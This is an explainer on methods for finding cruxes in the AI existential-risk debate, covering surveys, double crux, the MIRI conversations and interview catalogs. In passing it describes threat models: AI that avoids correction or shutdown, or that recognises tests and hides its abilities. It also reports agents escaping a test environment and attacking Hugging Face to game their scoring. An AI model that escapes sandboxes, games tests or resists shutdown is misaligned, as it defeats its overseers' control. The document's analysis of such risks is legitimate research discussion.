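# Methods for stating and mapping cruxes in the AI risk debate

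## What a crux is and what a map of disagreement should do

A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their answer to a larger question, or at least the probability they assign to that answer. In the debate over risk from artificial intelligence (AI), the larger question, or ultimate question, is usually whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. People who have studied the matter put the chance anywhere from far below 1% to above 50%. Researchers and forecasters have tried to find the sources of this disagreement in many ways, from structured conversations between two people to networks of probabilities and forecasting projects that run for weeks. A good method should produce a map of the disagreement that records which claims the parties dispute and how much each claim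 matters to their answers.

### How far apart the estimates are

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI venues. It collected answers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

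The survey asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reprints this 2023 wording, which sets no deadline and covers outcomes in which everyone survives. In the 2024 round, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

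The answers vary widely around the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, with individual answers as high as 100%. So about a quarter of these researchers put the chance at 1% or less, and about a quarter put it at 25% or more. The high answers pull the mean far above the median.

There are reasons not to lean too hard on these figures. Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts wrote to did not answer. The survey's authors also think that it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues it draws on, and they warn that even experts may judge an unprecedented risk badly. (Whether such probabilities are anything more than guesses is a dispute of its own.)

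Estimates from inside the companies can be much higher, but they are hard to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, gave more than 10% for extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% without a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The three were answering different questions, so Williams and Hubinger might disagree a lot, or Hubinger might simply expect regulation to reduce the risk.

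Definitions cause similar problems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Questions that look alike can get very different answers even within one survey. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts' respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not give the automation of every occupation the same chance until 2098. The researchers who ran the survey are not sure why.

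Some of the spread also comes from each person's own uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts to forecast AI progress and found that roughly half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from uncertainty within each expert. Two people who answer 5% and 20% may both be too unsure to insist on their number.

### Why some people worry and others don't

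The case for concern starts with the systems companies are trying to build, which would act on their own for long stretches and outdo people at most intellectual work. Developers train these systems rather than writing out their goals, so a system may end up pursuing something slightly different from what its developers wanted. If it is capable enough, it may gather resources and avoid correction, because both help with almost any goal. People are also handing over more and more decisions to AI, as David Krueger of the nonprofit Evitable argues in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). AI that does AI research could make all of this happen faster than anyone can react. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named automating AI research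 as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

People who doubt the case reject one or more of these steps. Some expect slower progress. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, in which 52.4% thought that AI still needs a fundamental breakthrough to match a well-trained person across most intellectual work. In interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Others accept that progress will be rapid but expect smaller failures to come first and prompt companies and governments to respond. They can assign a low probability to catastrophe while thinking the technology very dangerous. A reader commenting under Hanania's article made this point, saying that some of the optimistic forecasts surely assume that governments will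 ban or curb the technology.

### What makes a claim a crux

A claim B is a strict crux for a person's belief A if that person would drop A on learning that B was false. Suppose a skeptic, Otto, believes that AI will not cause an existential catastrophe. His stated reason is that dangerous autonomy in AI systems (roughly, the ability to operate, spread and resist shutdown without human help) would show up in testing before it caused a catastrophe, and that people would then deal with it. The claim about testing is a strict crux for Otto if he would give up his belief on learning that testing would miss dangerous autonomy.

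Few people in this debate hold a flat yes-or-no view, so the probabilistic form is usually more useful: B is a crux for a person if learning whether B is true would change their probability of A. Almost any claim meets this definition, even one that would shift someone from 10% to 9.9%, so the size of the change matters too. In practice, people reserve the word "crux" for claims that would change the probability a lot.

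It is easy to mistake other things for cruxes:

- A topic, such as "timelines" or "alignment", isn't a claim at all. Nobody can find out that timelines are false. Two people who say they disagree "about timelines" have found a place to start looking.
- A reason is a claim that someone offers in support of their view. Otto may also say that AI companies have a commercial interest in safe products. If he lost that reason and his number stayed where it was, it was never a crux.
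- An objection is a claim against someone else's argument, and it can be correct and still change nothing. "Only 10% of the researchers replied" is a fair objection to the AI Impacts survey. It won't move anyone who had never relied on the survey.

A practical way to test whether a claim is a crux for someone is to ask, "If you learned tomorrow that this claim is false, what would your estimate of the risk be?" People often find that giving up an argument they have defended at length would not change their estimate. Someone with several independent reasons, each sufficient alone, may have no strict crux.

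### Conditional probability and odds

C stands for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and W stands for the warning claim, that dangerous autonomy would show up in testing first. The conditional probability P(C | W) is the probability of C assuming that W is true. In the example here, which uses made-up numbers, Otto argues with Vera, who is more worried than he is.

| | Vera | Otto |
| --- | --- | --- |
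| Probability of W | 70% | 95% |
| Probability of C if W is true | 4% | 0.5% |
| Probability of C if W is false | 24% | 10.5% |
| Overall probability of C | 10% | 1% |

The last row follows from the others. For Vera:

P(C) = P(W) × P(C | W) + P(not W) × P(C | not W) = 0.70 × 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.24 = 0.10

W is a crux for her in the probabilistic sense, since learning whether W is true would move her from 10% to either 4% or 24%. Her 10% is the average of those two, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she expected to end up at 24% either way, her 10% would be a mistake.

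The table also shows how much of the disagreement is about W. If Otto adopted Vera's 70% for W and kept his other numbers, his overall probability would rise from 1% to 3.5%, still well short of her 10%. The rest of the gap comes from their different views of what would happen afterwards, with or without a warning, and an argument about testing won't change those views.

Odds express the same belief as a ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. Vera's 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Her 24%, if W turns out false, is odds of 24 to 76, about 2.8 times as high. That factor measures the strength of the evidence. On her numbers, a failure of warning is about 2.8 times as likely in futures with a catastrophe (72%) as in futures without one (about 25%).

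Odds matter here because large differences between small probabilities can look small in percentage points. Going from 0.1% to 1%, from 1% to 10%, or from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by about ten. The two camps in a 2023 forecasting project on AI risk had medians of 20% and 0.12%, which differ by about 20 percentage points but by a factor of about 200 in odds. Whether two people have moved closer together can also depend on the scale. If Vera and Otto both learned that W was false, they would be at 24% and 10.5%. Their gap would have grown from 9 to 13.5 percentage points but shrunk from a factor of 11 to a factor of 2.7 in odds.

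### Five standards for judging a method

A map of disagreement can be accurate without being useful, or it can be useful to one side while caricaturing the other. Five standards cover most of the ways a map can fail.

The parties to a disagreement should recognize their own views in a map of it. The mapmaker can test this by showing each party the summary of their position and asking whether they would sign it. Press coverage of the 2023 AI Impacts survey would have done badly on this test. As Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts, the headlines attributed to researchers a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That misstates the view of any respondent who wrote 5% with permanent disempowerment in mind.

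A map of disagreement should also show which items produce the gap between two people's final answers, which a list of everything they disagree about doesn't do. A reader should be able to tell, for example, roughly how much of the gap comes from W and how much comes from what happens after a warning.

The third standard is whether anyone can check the crux, ideally by a known date and at a cost somebody would pay. W is hard to check. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it. Otto could say that dangerous behavior showed up in testing, as he predicted. Vera could answer that the test failed to contain the agents. Unless they agree beforehand on what would count,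 an event like this won't change either of their minds.

A question can also be easy to check and still miss the dispute. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked for the chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-term world events) gave 70%. Because the two groups' forecasts are so close, the answer will do little to settle a dispute about extinction.

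The fourth question is whether anyone's belief changes. Answering it requires recording people's probabilities before and after, because people remember their old views badly. A change alone proves little, since people also shift out of politeness or fatigue. But if a supposed crux is settled and nobody's probability changes, it probably wasn't a crux.

The last test is whether a decision-maker can use the result. A probability of catastrophe doesn't determine which policy to choose. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to the worst outcomes when three versions of the question were pooled. The respondents split almost evenly on which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic: 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. Another commenter under Hanania's article thought that a 2%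 and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response. If that is right, a regulator gains little from learning which of the two is correct. A regulator would gain more from learning whether testing gives reliable warning, because that bears directly on whether to make release depend on test results.

These standards tend to conflict. The more precisely someone words a question to make it checkable, the more likely the parties are to say it is no longer what they were arguing about.

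### The methods

| Method | What it takes in | What it produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Double crux | Two people who disagree and are willing to talk | A claim that they dispute and that is a crux for both |
| Interviews and catalogs of objections | Conversations with many people, or their writings | A sorted list of views and objections |
| Argument map | Texts or debates | A diagram of claims and of what supports or attacks what, without probabilities |
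| Premise chain | One argument, split into successive steps | A probability for each step given the earlier ones, and their product |
| Belief network | Uncertain claims and their direct causes | A graph of conditional probabilities that shows how a change in one claim affects the others |
| Resolvable forecasting question | A vague claim in dispute | A question with a date, a threshold and written rules for settling it |
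| Value of information and value of discrimination | Forecasts of the ultimate question, conditional on the answer to another question | A score for how far that answer should move one person, or change the gap between two |
| Adversarial collaboration | Opposing camps that accept a common procedure | Shared questions, an account of what remains in dispute, and often forecasts from before and after |

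## Double crux: two people looking for the claim that would change both minds

Double crux is a method for finding a disputed claim that is a crux for both people. The claim itself is also called a double crux. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, developed the method and published an account of it in 2016. CFAR meant it for arguments in which people repeat their conclusions, decide that the other side is stupid or biased, or agree to disagree and learn nothing. CFAR also hoped the method would help people think about hard subjects such as existential risk.

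### The procedure and its logic

The steps go roughly in this order:

1. The two people agree on the claim they dispute. They define its terms and, where they can, turn it into a question about what someone should do, because people find it easier to evaluate "do X before Y" than "X is better than Y".
2. Each person lists their own cruxes, preferably alone and before hearing the other's, by asking what would make them give up their view.
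3. They compare lists and look for a claim that would change both their minds and on which they disagree.
4. They make that claim concrete, with numbers and observable events where possible. Then each imagines it settled one way and the other, and notices whether they would really change their mind.
5. They check the claim if they can. If they can't, they treat it as the new disputed claim and repeat the search one level down.

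CFAR advises people to keep the current wording on paper or a whiteboard. Either person may propose a change, but both should always know which sentence they are discussing.

CFAR's example is about school uniforms. One person believes A, that middle school students should wear uniforms, and the other doesn't. They find that they also disagree about B, that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. B is a double crux if both people accept that A is true if B is true, and false if B is false. Settling B would then settle their dispute about A. The supporter of uniforms, who already believes both claims, concedes that she would give up A if B turned out false, and the opponent concedes that he would accept A if B turned out true.

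Together, the two if-then statements mean that A is true exactly when B is. They hold because of what both people think about schools, so B can still help explain their disagreement about A, and it can be much easier to investigate. Sabien's *Double Crux*, the version in CFAR's handbook, therefore counts agreement on the if-then statements as success, even if nobody has yet found out whether B is true.

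### A worked example on AI risk

Vera and Otto, the invented pair from the previous section, put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and 1% respectively. They begin badly, with Vera saying that AI is too dangerous to leave to companies and Otto saying that people panic about every new technology. So they look for a decision they would make differently. Vera wants governments to pause the training of more capable AI systems, and Otto doesn't. The claim they dispute, A, is that training can go on without a pause.

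Vera and Otto each list their reasons. Vera wants a pause because companies are racing each other, because nobody can check what goals a system has picked up in training, and because the first sign of a dangerous system might be a disaster. Otto writes that companies want to sell safe products, that a pause would give the lead to less careful countries, and that dangerous autonomy would show up in testing before it caused a catastrophe.

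Otto asks whether Vera would drop the pause if the companies stopped racing. She wouldn't, since a test could fool a careful company too. Vera asks whether Otto would accept a pause if companies had no commercial interest in safety. He wouldn't, because regulators could force them to test. Otto then asks, "Suppose we never learn to read a system's goals, but tests always reveal the dangerous ones in time to stop them. Would you still want a pause?" Vera says she'd want the tests to be compulsory, but she could accept not having a pause. She asks what he would want if the first dangerous system passed every test. Otto starts to say that a pause would still give others the lead, but then admits that he wouldn't want anyone to win a race to build something nobody can test, and that he would support a pause.

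The double crux is W, the warning claim. Suppose Vera and Otto would both favor a pause if the chance of catastrophe were above 5%. Using the numbers from the previous section, learning that W is true would lower Vera's estimate from 10% to 4%, so she would stop supporting a pause. Learning that W is false would raise Otto's from 1% to 10.5%, so he would start supporting one. W can change both minds because they are arguing about a decision, and either estimate could cross the 5% threshold. If they had argued about whether a catastrophe will happen, they would have found no double crux in the strict sense, because both already think it unlikely and would still think so whatever they learned about W.

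Settling W would end the argument about the pause, though it wouldn't make their probabilities equal.

W is still too vague to check, so they try a stricter version: at least a year before any AI system causes a disaster by copying itself or evading shutdown, testers will have seen a system try to do one of these things and published the result. This is clearer, but it might take a disaster to prove it wrong, so they ask why they disagree about it. Otto expects a warning because he thinks abilities grow gradually and weaker systems would try the same things clumsily. Vera expects a capable system to recognize a test and behave well until it is over. The next claim they dispute is that systems that can recognize tests will hide dangerous abilities during them, which researchers can study with existing systems.

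### Which disputes it suits

CFAR lists four things people need before they start: willingness to consider that they might be the one who is wrong, an assumption of good faith, a belief that the question has a true answer, and curiosity. If only one person knows the method, that person can still ask, "What do you see that I don't?" But CFAR warns that a request to discuss underlying reasons can sound like a trap to someone who is already angry. Sabien adds that double crux may be the wrong tool under time pressure, when the issue doesn't matter much, or when the relationship is strained.

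Eli Tyre, who taught and developed the method at CFAR, thinks it works best for disagreements about what to do between people with similar goals. In one conversation he describes, two people who disagreed about open borders found they had very different ideas of how many people would immigrate. They resolved it with available statistics and a rough calculation. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, he also recommends the method for intuitions that people hold strongly but wouldn't act on without research.

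Disputes about AI risk fit this description only in part. Nearly everyone involved wants to avoid extinction, and there are real decisions to make. But no statistics exist to settle whether testing would give a warning, so the two people may find the claim that would change both their minds and still not change their probabilities.

### The evidence is mostly testimony

Sabien acknowledges in the handbook that the method "has yet to receive formal study". CFAR's evidence comes from its instructors' experience, reports from participants and a set of questionnaires. At its workshops, pairs chose something they disagreed about and worked on it for about 20 minutes, with staff available to help. Of 124 people who answered the questions afterwards, 49% said they had found a double crux. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the value of the conversation at 7.8 on average, with an average of 8.1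 among those who reported a double crux and 7.6 among the others.

The difference is half a point, and the participants were judging their own conversations. A good conversation may also make people more inclined to think they found a double crux. Nobody in this sample used another method, and the questionnaire had no question about whether anyone had changed their mind.

In an informal comparison at one CFAR workshop, half the participants learned double crux, while the other half discussed how arguments go wrong and what a good one looks like. Sabien reported that the double crux group did noticeably better when later trying to resolve disagreements. He also noticed that the other group hadn't learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions. The advantage may have come from that step, which people can take without looking for a shared crux.

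Public examples are scarce, and the best-known ones are inconclusive. *Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"* (Constantin, 2017) describes a conversation about projects in Constantin's community that try to improve how people think. She and her partner, John, agreed that their disagreement depended on whether these projects were making progress. He thought they were, and she hadn't seen evidence that convinced her. They considered this a double crux, but finding it didn't resolve their disagreement.

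Sabien would still call it progress if a pair settled B and one of them found that their belief in A hadn't shifted. The two may understand each other better, but if that also counts as success, it is hard to see what result would count against the method.

Double crux also spread slowly. The LessWrong user Raemon noted in *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")* that it hadn't moved far beyond circles close to CFAR and that people mostly learned it by word of mouth. The technique may be too hard to learn from a description.

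### Lewis's objection

In *Contra double crux* (2017), Gregory Lewis argued that double cruxes rarely exist. When thoughtful people have considered a difficult question, their answer usually rests on many considerations, none of them decisive. Lewis gave his own views on God's existence and the top rate of tax as examples. If someone refuted his best argument on either question, he might become less confident, but he often wouldn't change sides. A double crux should be much rarer than a single crux, because both people must have the same one.

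Someone can have good reasons for a view without having a strict crux. Suppose someone starts at even odds on whether AI will be safe, then finds six independent considerations that each double the odds in favor of safety. They end at 64 to 1, or a risk of about 1.5%. Losing any one of the six would still leave them at 32 to 1, or about 3%. Someone who disagreed with them slightly about all six could reach a very different number, and searching for a single decisive claim would not explain the difference.

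Lewis also thinks cruxes often matter more to one person than to the other. He had a bet with Carl Shulman about the quality of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Lewis expected to become favorable to MIRI if he lost, but Shulman might well have stayed favorable even if he had lost, because his opinion rested on other evidence.

Lewis proposed a test for whether a claimed crux is real. If giving up B means giving up A, then A can't be true without B, and nobody should be more confident of A than of B. Someone who is 90% sure that a tax increase would be bad, and who says that everything depends on whether it would cause a recession, should be at least 90% sure that it would cause one. He predicted that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people skilled at the method would break this rule, and he offered to bet on it.

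Otto breaks Lewis's rule, because he is 99% sure that there will be no existential catastrophe but only 95% sure of W. The rule is a little too strict, since people can change their minds without dropping to zero. But even if Otto would fall to 50% on learning that W is false, he shouldn't be above 97.5% now (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5). So W is a crux for his view on a pause, and learning that it is false would change his probability of catastrophe a lot, but W isn't a crux for his belief that there will be no catastrophe.

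Lewis instead recommends a practice he has seen among very good philosophers. Both people offer the considerations that move them most. They rank these by how much their confidence depends on each and how likely either person is to change their mind about it, then discuss them in that order, moving on when the next one looks more promising. They don't need a claim that is decisive for either of them. If one of them turns out not to know an important argument, they may do better to stop and read about it. Lewis thinks double crux gets credit that belongs to habits like these, above all a willingness to cooperate and to be wrong.

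### What the defenders answered

Tyre agreed with much of this, including the point about lopsided cruxes, but thought double cruxes were more common than Lewis supposed. He gave the example of someone who believes that gravity accelerates falling objects at 9.8 meters per second squared because of textbooks, school experiments, and trust in science. If that person learned they were on the moon, all those reasons would stop mattering. People who seem to disagree about a large body of evidence may really disagree about which evidence is relevant, and they may not notice because each takes their own background assumption for granted.

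Two people arguing about AI can trade evidence about today's systems for an hour when one of them thinks the systems that matter will work quite differently. Discussing whether today's systems are a guide to later ones would then do more to resolve their disagreement than any of that evidence.

Sabien replied that most people often have one consideration that outweighs the others, plus justifications they added later. He said he would value the technique highly if people could find double cruxes in 40 to 70% of disagreements, and would lean toward giving it up if they could find them in only 10 to 25%. The 49% from CFAR's questionnaires supports him, but it comes from people who chose their own topics at a workshop on the method and decided for themselves what counted.

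Other defenders said the method still works when nobody has a strict crux, because people can look for whichever consideration would move them most. Lewis thought this was sensible but no longer double crux, which makes the disagreement partly about a name. Tyre's optimism seems reasonable for a practical choice, such as whether to pause training or require a test. A considered estimate of the risk over the rest of the century looks more like the beliefs Lewis had in mind. Researchers can use forecasts to test whether one large crux or many small differences separate such estimates.

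### The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations

The fullest public record of people looking for the source of their disagreement about AI risk is a series of chatroom conversations that MIRI hosted between September and November 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who thought humanity's prospects were very poor, argued with several more hopeful researchers, starting with Richard Ngo. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated that first conversation, and shared documents held running summaries. The participants didn't follow CFAR's double crux procedure. Yudkowsky said in a later chat with Scott Alexander that they had been "very much winging it".

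The conversation with Richard Ngo started from how hard it is to align an AI system, meaning to get it to do what its developers intend, and moved down several levels from there. According to MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky argued that preventing later AI systems from destroying the world would take a very capable system, and that any such system would have to search through possible futures and pick the actions that lead to high-scoring ones. He called this consequentialism and thought it very dangerous by default. Soares compared such a plan to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target through fog and mirrors. A system that corrects for every other kind of interference will also tend to correct for people who try to shut it down.

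Their candidate crux became whether an AI system capable enough to protect the world must be a consequentialist in this sense. But Ngo doubted that the concept was much use for predicting what such systems would be like. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a reader's notes on the series, describes the same disagreement. Yudkowsky treated consequentialism and recursive self-improvement as abstractions that apply to the real world, while Ngo thought they were wrong or at least messier to apply than Yudkowsky believed. They couldn't settle the candidate crux while they disagreed about whether "consequentialist" was a useful term.

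The dispute between Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky was easier to turn into predictions. Christiano expected developers to scale up existing technology over the coming decades, with a gradual and fairly predictable increase in its effects. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build artificial general intelligence, that its arrival would be a surprise, and that it would quickly become powerful enough to save or destroy the world. This dispute bears directly on W, because gradual progress would give weaker systems more time to show dangerous behavior before stronger ones arrive. The two returned to the subject several times and discussed what their views implied for near-term AI progress.

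In the last conversation, held in November, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed why an AI system's abilities might carry over to new situations more readily than its good behavior (*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, 2022). MIRI's summary of the series reports no change of mind on the main questions.

The participants gave explanations in the open discussion that followed, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. A commenter quoted Ngo's view that different attitudes toward high-level abstractions had held the conversations back. Ngo didn't think more debate with Yudkowsky would help much. He suggested that people try to understand Yudkowsky's worldview well enough to reach its conclusions themselves, then explain those conclusions in new ways that might yield clearer cruxes. Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky reasoned about the future somewhat differently, but that a large difference in communication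 style mattered more. He also felt that Yudkowsky was overselling his own way of thinking.

Soares complained more specifically that people often describe hopeful futures by listing their properties, and can lose track of whether those properties fit together, like someone who claims to imagine a number that is both even and odd. He asked Rohin Shah to describe at least one hopeful future in full detail. Shah told another commenter that he had given a fairly concrete answer whenever someone asked for one.

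Another exchange in that discussion shows how a promising crux can cover less than it seems to. Shah had suggested that if people could oversee an AI system well enough to understand everything it knew and re-engineer it, they would solve alignment. The commenter Vaniver objected that people might find the system's plan so convincing that they went ahead before discovering what was wrong with it, or that someone might steal the system and run it anyway. Shah replied that he had meant only the technical problem and had left theft aside. Someone could therefore agree with him completely about oversight and still expect a catastrophe.

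Rob Bensinger of MIRI also compiled a list, reprinted in *What is AI alignment about* (2022), of important questions on which people in the field seem to disagree a lot. The first questions are how hard alignment is, what the central obstacles are and what kind of difficulty it is. Ngo and Yudkowsky started with similar questions. Such questions are useful for finding people who disagree, but they are topics rather than cruxes.

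### Signs that it isn't working

People may offer a crux because it is unlikely to make them change their minds. Otto could say that he would change his mind if an AI system escaped and killed a million people. He may mean it, but he concedes nothing today, and nobody would want to wait for the answer. Vera could say that she would relax if someone proved mathematically that advanced AI can't do harm. It helps to ask each person how likely they think the claim is to go against them, and by when. If the answer is "almost certainly never", they should look for another crux, however much this one would move them. People also hide cruxes, sometimes without meaning to. Sabien describes someone who buries the reason that matters in a list of eleven supporting points, so that the other person wastes time on the rest.

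A crux can also be as vague as the claim it was meant to explain. "Alignment is hard" and "AI systems will seek power" both sound more specific than "AI is dangerous", but two people can agree on either sentence and mean different things by it. Sabien retells a story about intelligence analysts in the 1950s who all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report. When their colleague Sherman Kent asked what they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Vera and Otto could each write down how a few imaginary test results would bear on W, then compare their answers. If they disagree about what the results would show, they haven't finished defining the claim.

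Sometimes only one person has a crux. If Vera would want a pause whether or not testing gives a warning, then W is a crux only for Otto. Tyre says that single cruxes are often enough to make progress, but the pair should say openly that only Otto has one. Otherwise they may spend months on evidence that could change only his mind, and then one may accuse the other of bad faith.

The search can also fail because neither person knows enough about the subject. A reader of the handbook described a discussion, with several people who practiced double crux, about whether a surgeon was operating correctly. None of them knew any medicine, but they kept looking for a testable claim among their existing beliefs instead of reading about surgery.

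## Interviews and catalogs of objections

Double crux examines one pair of people's disagreement at a time, and the claim that would change Vera's and Otto's minds may not change anyone else's. To learn which objections are common among AI researchers or in public debate, someone has to ask many people or read what they have written. The result is a catalog, a sorted list of objections to the case for catastrophe. Few catalogs record whether a person's estimate of the risk depends on an objection, so most don't show which objections are cruxes.

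### How to collect objections

An interviewer who wants to find every serious objection should look for people who are likely to hold different views, such as engineers, economists, critics of the whole subject and people who have changed their minds. That sample can't show how common an objection is. To estimate that, the interviewer should invite a random selection from a defined list of people, such as everyone who published at a certain conference, and record who refuses.

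Interviewers should ask open questions first. A question like "What do you expect to happen as AI gets more capable?" lets people give reasons the interviewer hasn't thought of, while a list of options tempts them to pick whichever sounds most respectable. Interviewers should then present the same argument to everyone in the same words, because otherwise differences in the answers may come from the wording.

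Then someone has to code the answers, which means sorting them into categories. Two people should do this separately, using the same written definitions, and compare results. Simple agreement can flatter them. Suppose they look for objections about testing in 100 interviews, each finds 20, and they agree on 90 of the interviews. By chance alone they would agree on about 68, since 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

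κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

A low value often means that a category is vague. "We'd notice in time" could be about testing, slow progress or alert governments.

Interviewers commonly stop when several conversations in a row produce no new objections. This method finds common objections but can miss rare ones. An objection that one person in 20 holds has a 21% chance of never coming up in 30 interviews, and about a 5% chance in 60. If all 60 people do similar work, the interviewer may also miss objections held by people outside that group.

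To find out whether an objection is a crux, the interviewer asks for the person's estimate of the risk, then asks what it would be if the objection were wrong. If the estimate doesn't change, the interviewer asks why. For example, if someone says that advanced AI is too far away to worry about, the interviewer can ask what their estimate would be if they learned it would arrive within five years. If they answer, "Still close to zero, because we could switch it off," the interviewer has found a more important objection than the one they first gave.

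### Five optimists

In 2019, Asya Bergal, Robert Long and colleagues at AI Impacts interviewed researchers who were relatively hopeful that advanced AI would be safe. They spoke with Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the economist Robin Hanson. The conversations were open and wide-ranging, and Bergal summarized them in 2020.

All five seemed to expect AI to develop without a sudden jump. Shah was optimistic mainly because he thought people would probably fix problems as they came up, and Christiano and Gleave gave similar reasons. This argument is close to W, Otto's warning claim, but it also depends on a second claim, that developers would fix the cause once they saw the problem. Bergal thought people at MIRI disagreed with both parts because they expected faster progress and expected developers to patch over a problem and carry on.

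Shah and Christiano also said that evidence about how the institutions involved handle safety problems could change their views. Such answers make these interviews more useful than many larger studies for finding cruxes. But five people chosen for their optimism can't show what optimists in general believe, and several of the five worked on AI safety. Someone who thinks the whole subject is confused might have given quite different reasons.

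### From Gates's interviews to Field's survey

Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed about 100 AI researchers in early 2022, most of whom had published at large machine-learning conferences. Gates asked when they expected very general AI, then presented standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. One argument was that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended. Another was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, whatever their goals.

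The researchers all responded to much the same arguments, so their objections can be compared. Gates could also answer an objection and hear the researcher's reply, which helps to separate a passing remark from a considered view. But this means the later answers partly reflect Gates's arguments, and some researchers said afterwards that the interview had changed their beliefs. People may also concede a point to a polite interviewer that they wouldn't concede to a colleague. An interviewer who wants to argue should therefore record the person's view and estimate first, and keep the objections raised before the argument separate from those raised during it.

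Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, turned objections from 42 of Gates's transcripts into a questionnaire. A language model extracted the main objections and counterarguments, and Field rewrote the top nine as statements, some favorable to concern about AI and some not. Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, mainly authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program that supported the survey.

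Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
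| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
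| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that people who expected AI to remain a tool without goals were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn AI off. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. Those who held it knew fewer AI safety terms and wanted AGI sooner. People with the opposite view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, expect AI to develop self-preservation drives and are concerned about catastrophe.

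Field treats these as two distinct worldviews, but the same correlations could appear if most people stood somewhere between the two extremes. Someone can also hold most of the tool view and still worry about AI. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* doubts that AI can act on its own motivations, but says governments and criminals could do terrible damage with it.

The table offers a better clue to where the crux might be. Safety researchers and academics differ by 1.64 points on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving system, but by only 0.36 points on whether self-preservation drives will emerge. They differ slightly more on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, but that is almost the conclusion they are debating. So for these two groups, asking whether people could still switch an AI off may be more useful than asking whether it will have drives of its own. This comparison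 includes at most ten safety researchers, so it is only a starting point.

### Do skeptics just not know the arguments?

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which doesn't match the detailed results.) For scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than people, 58% knew at most the name.

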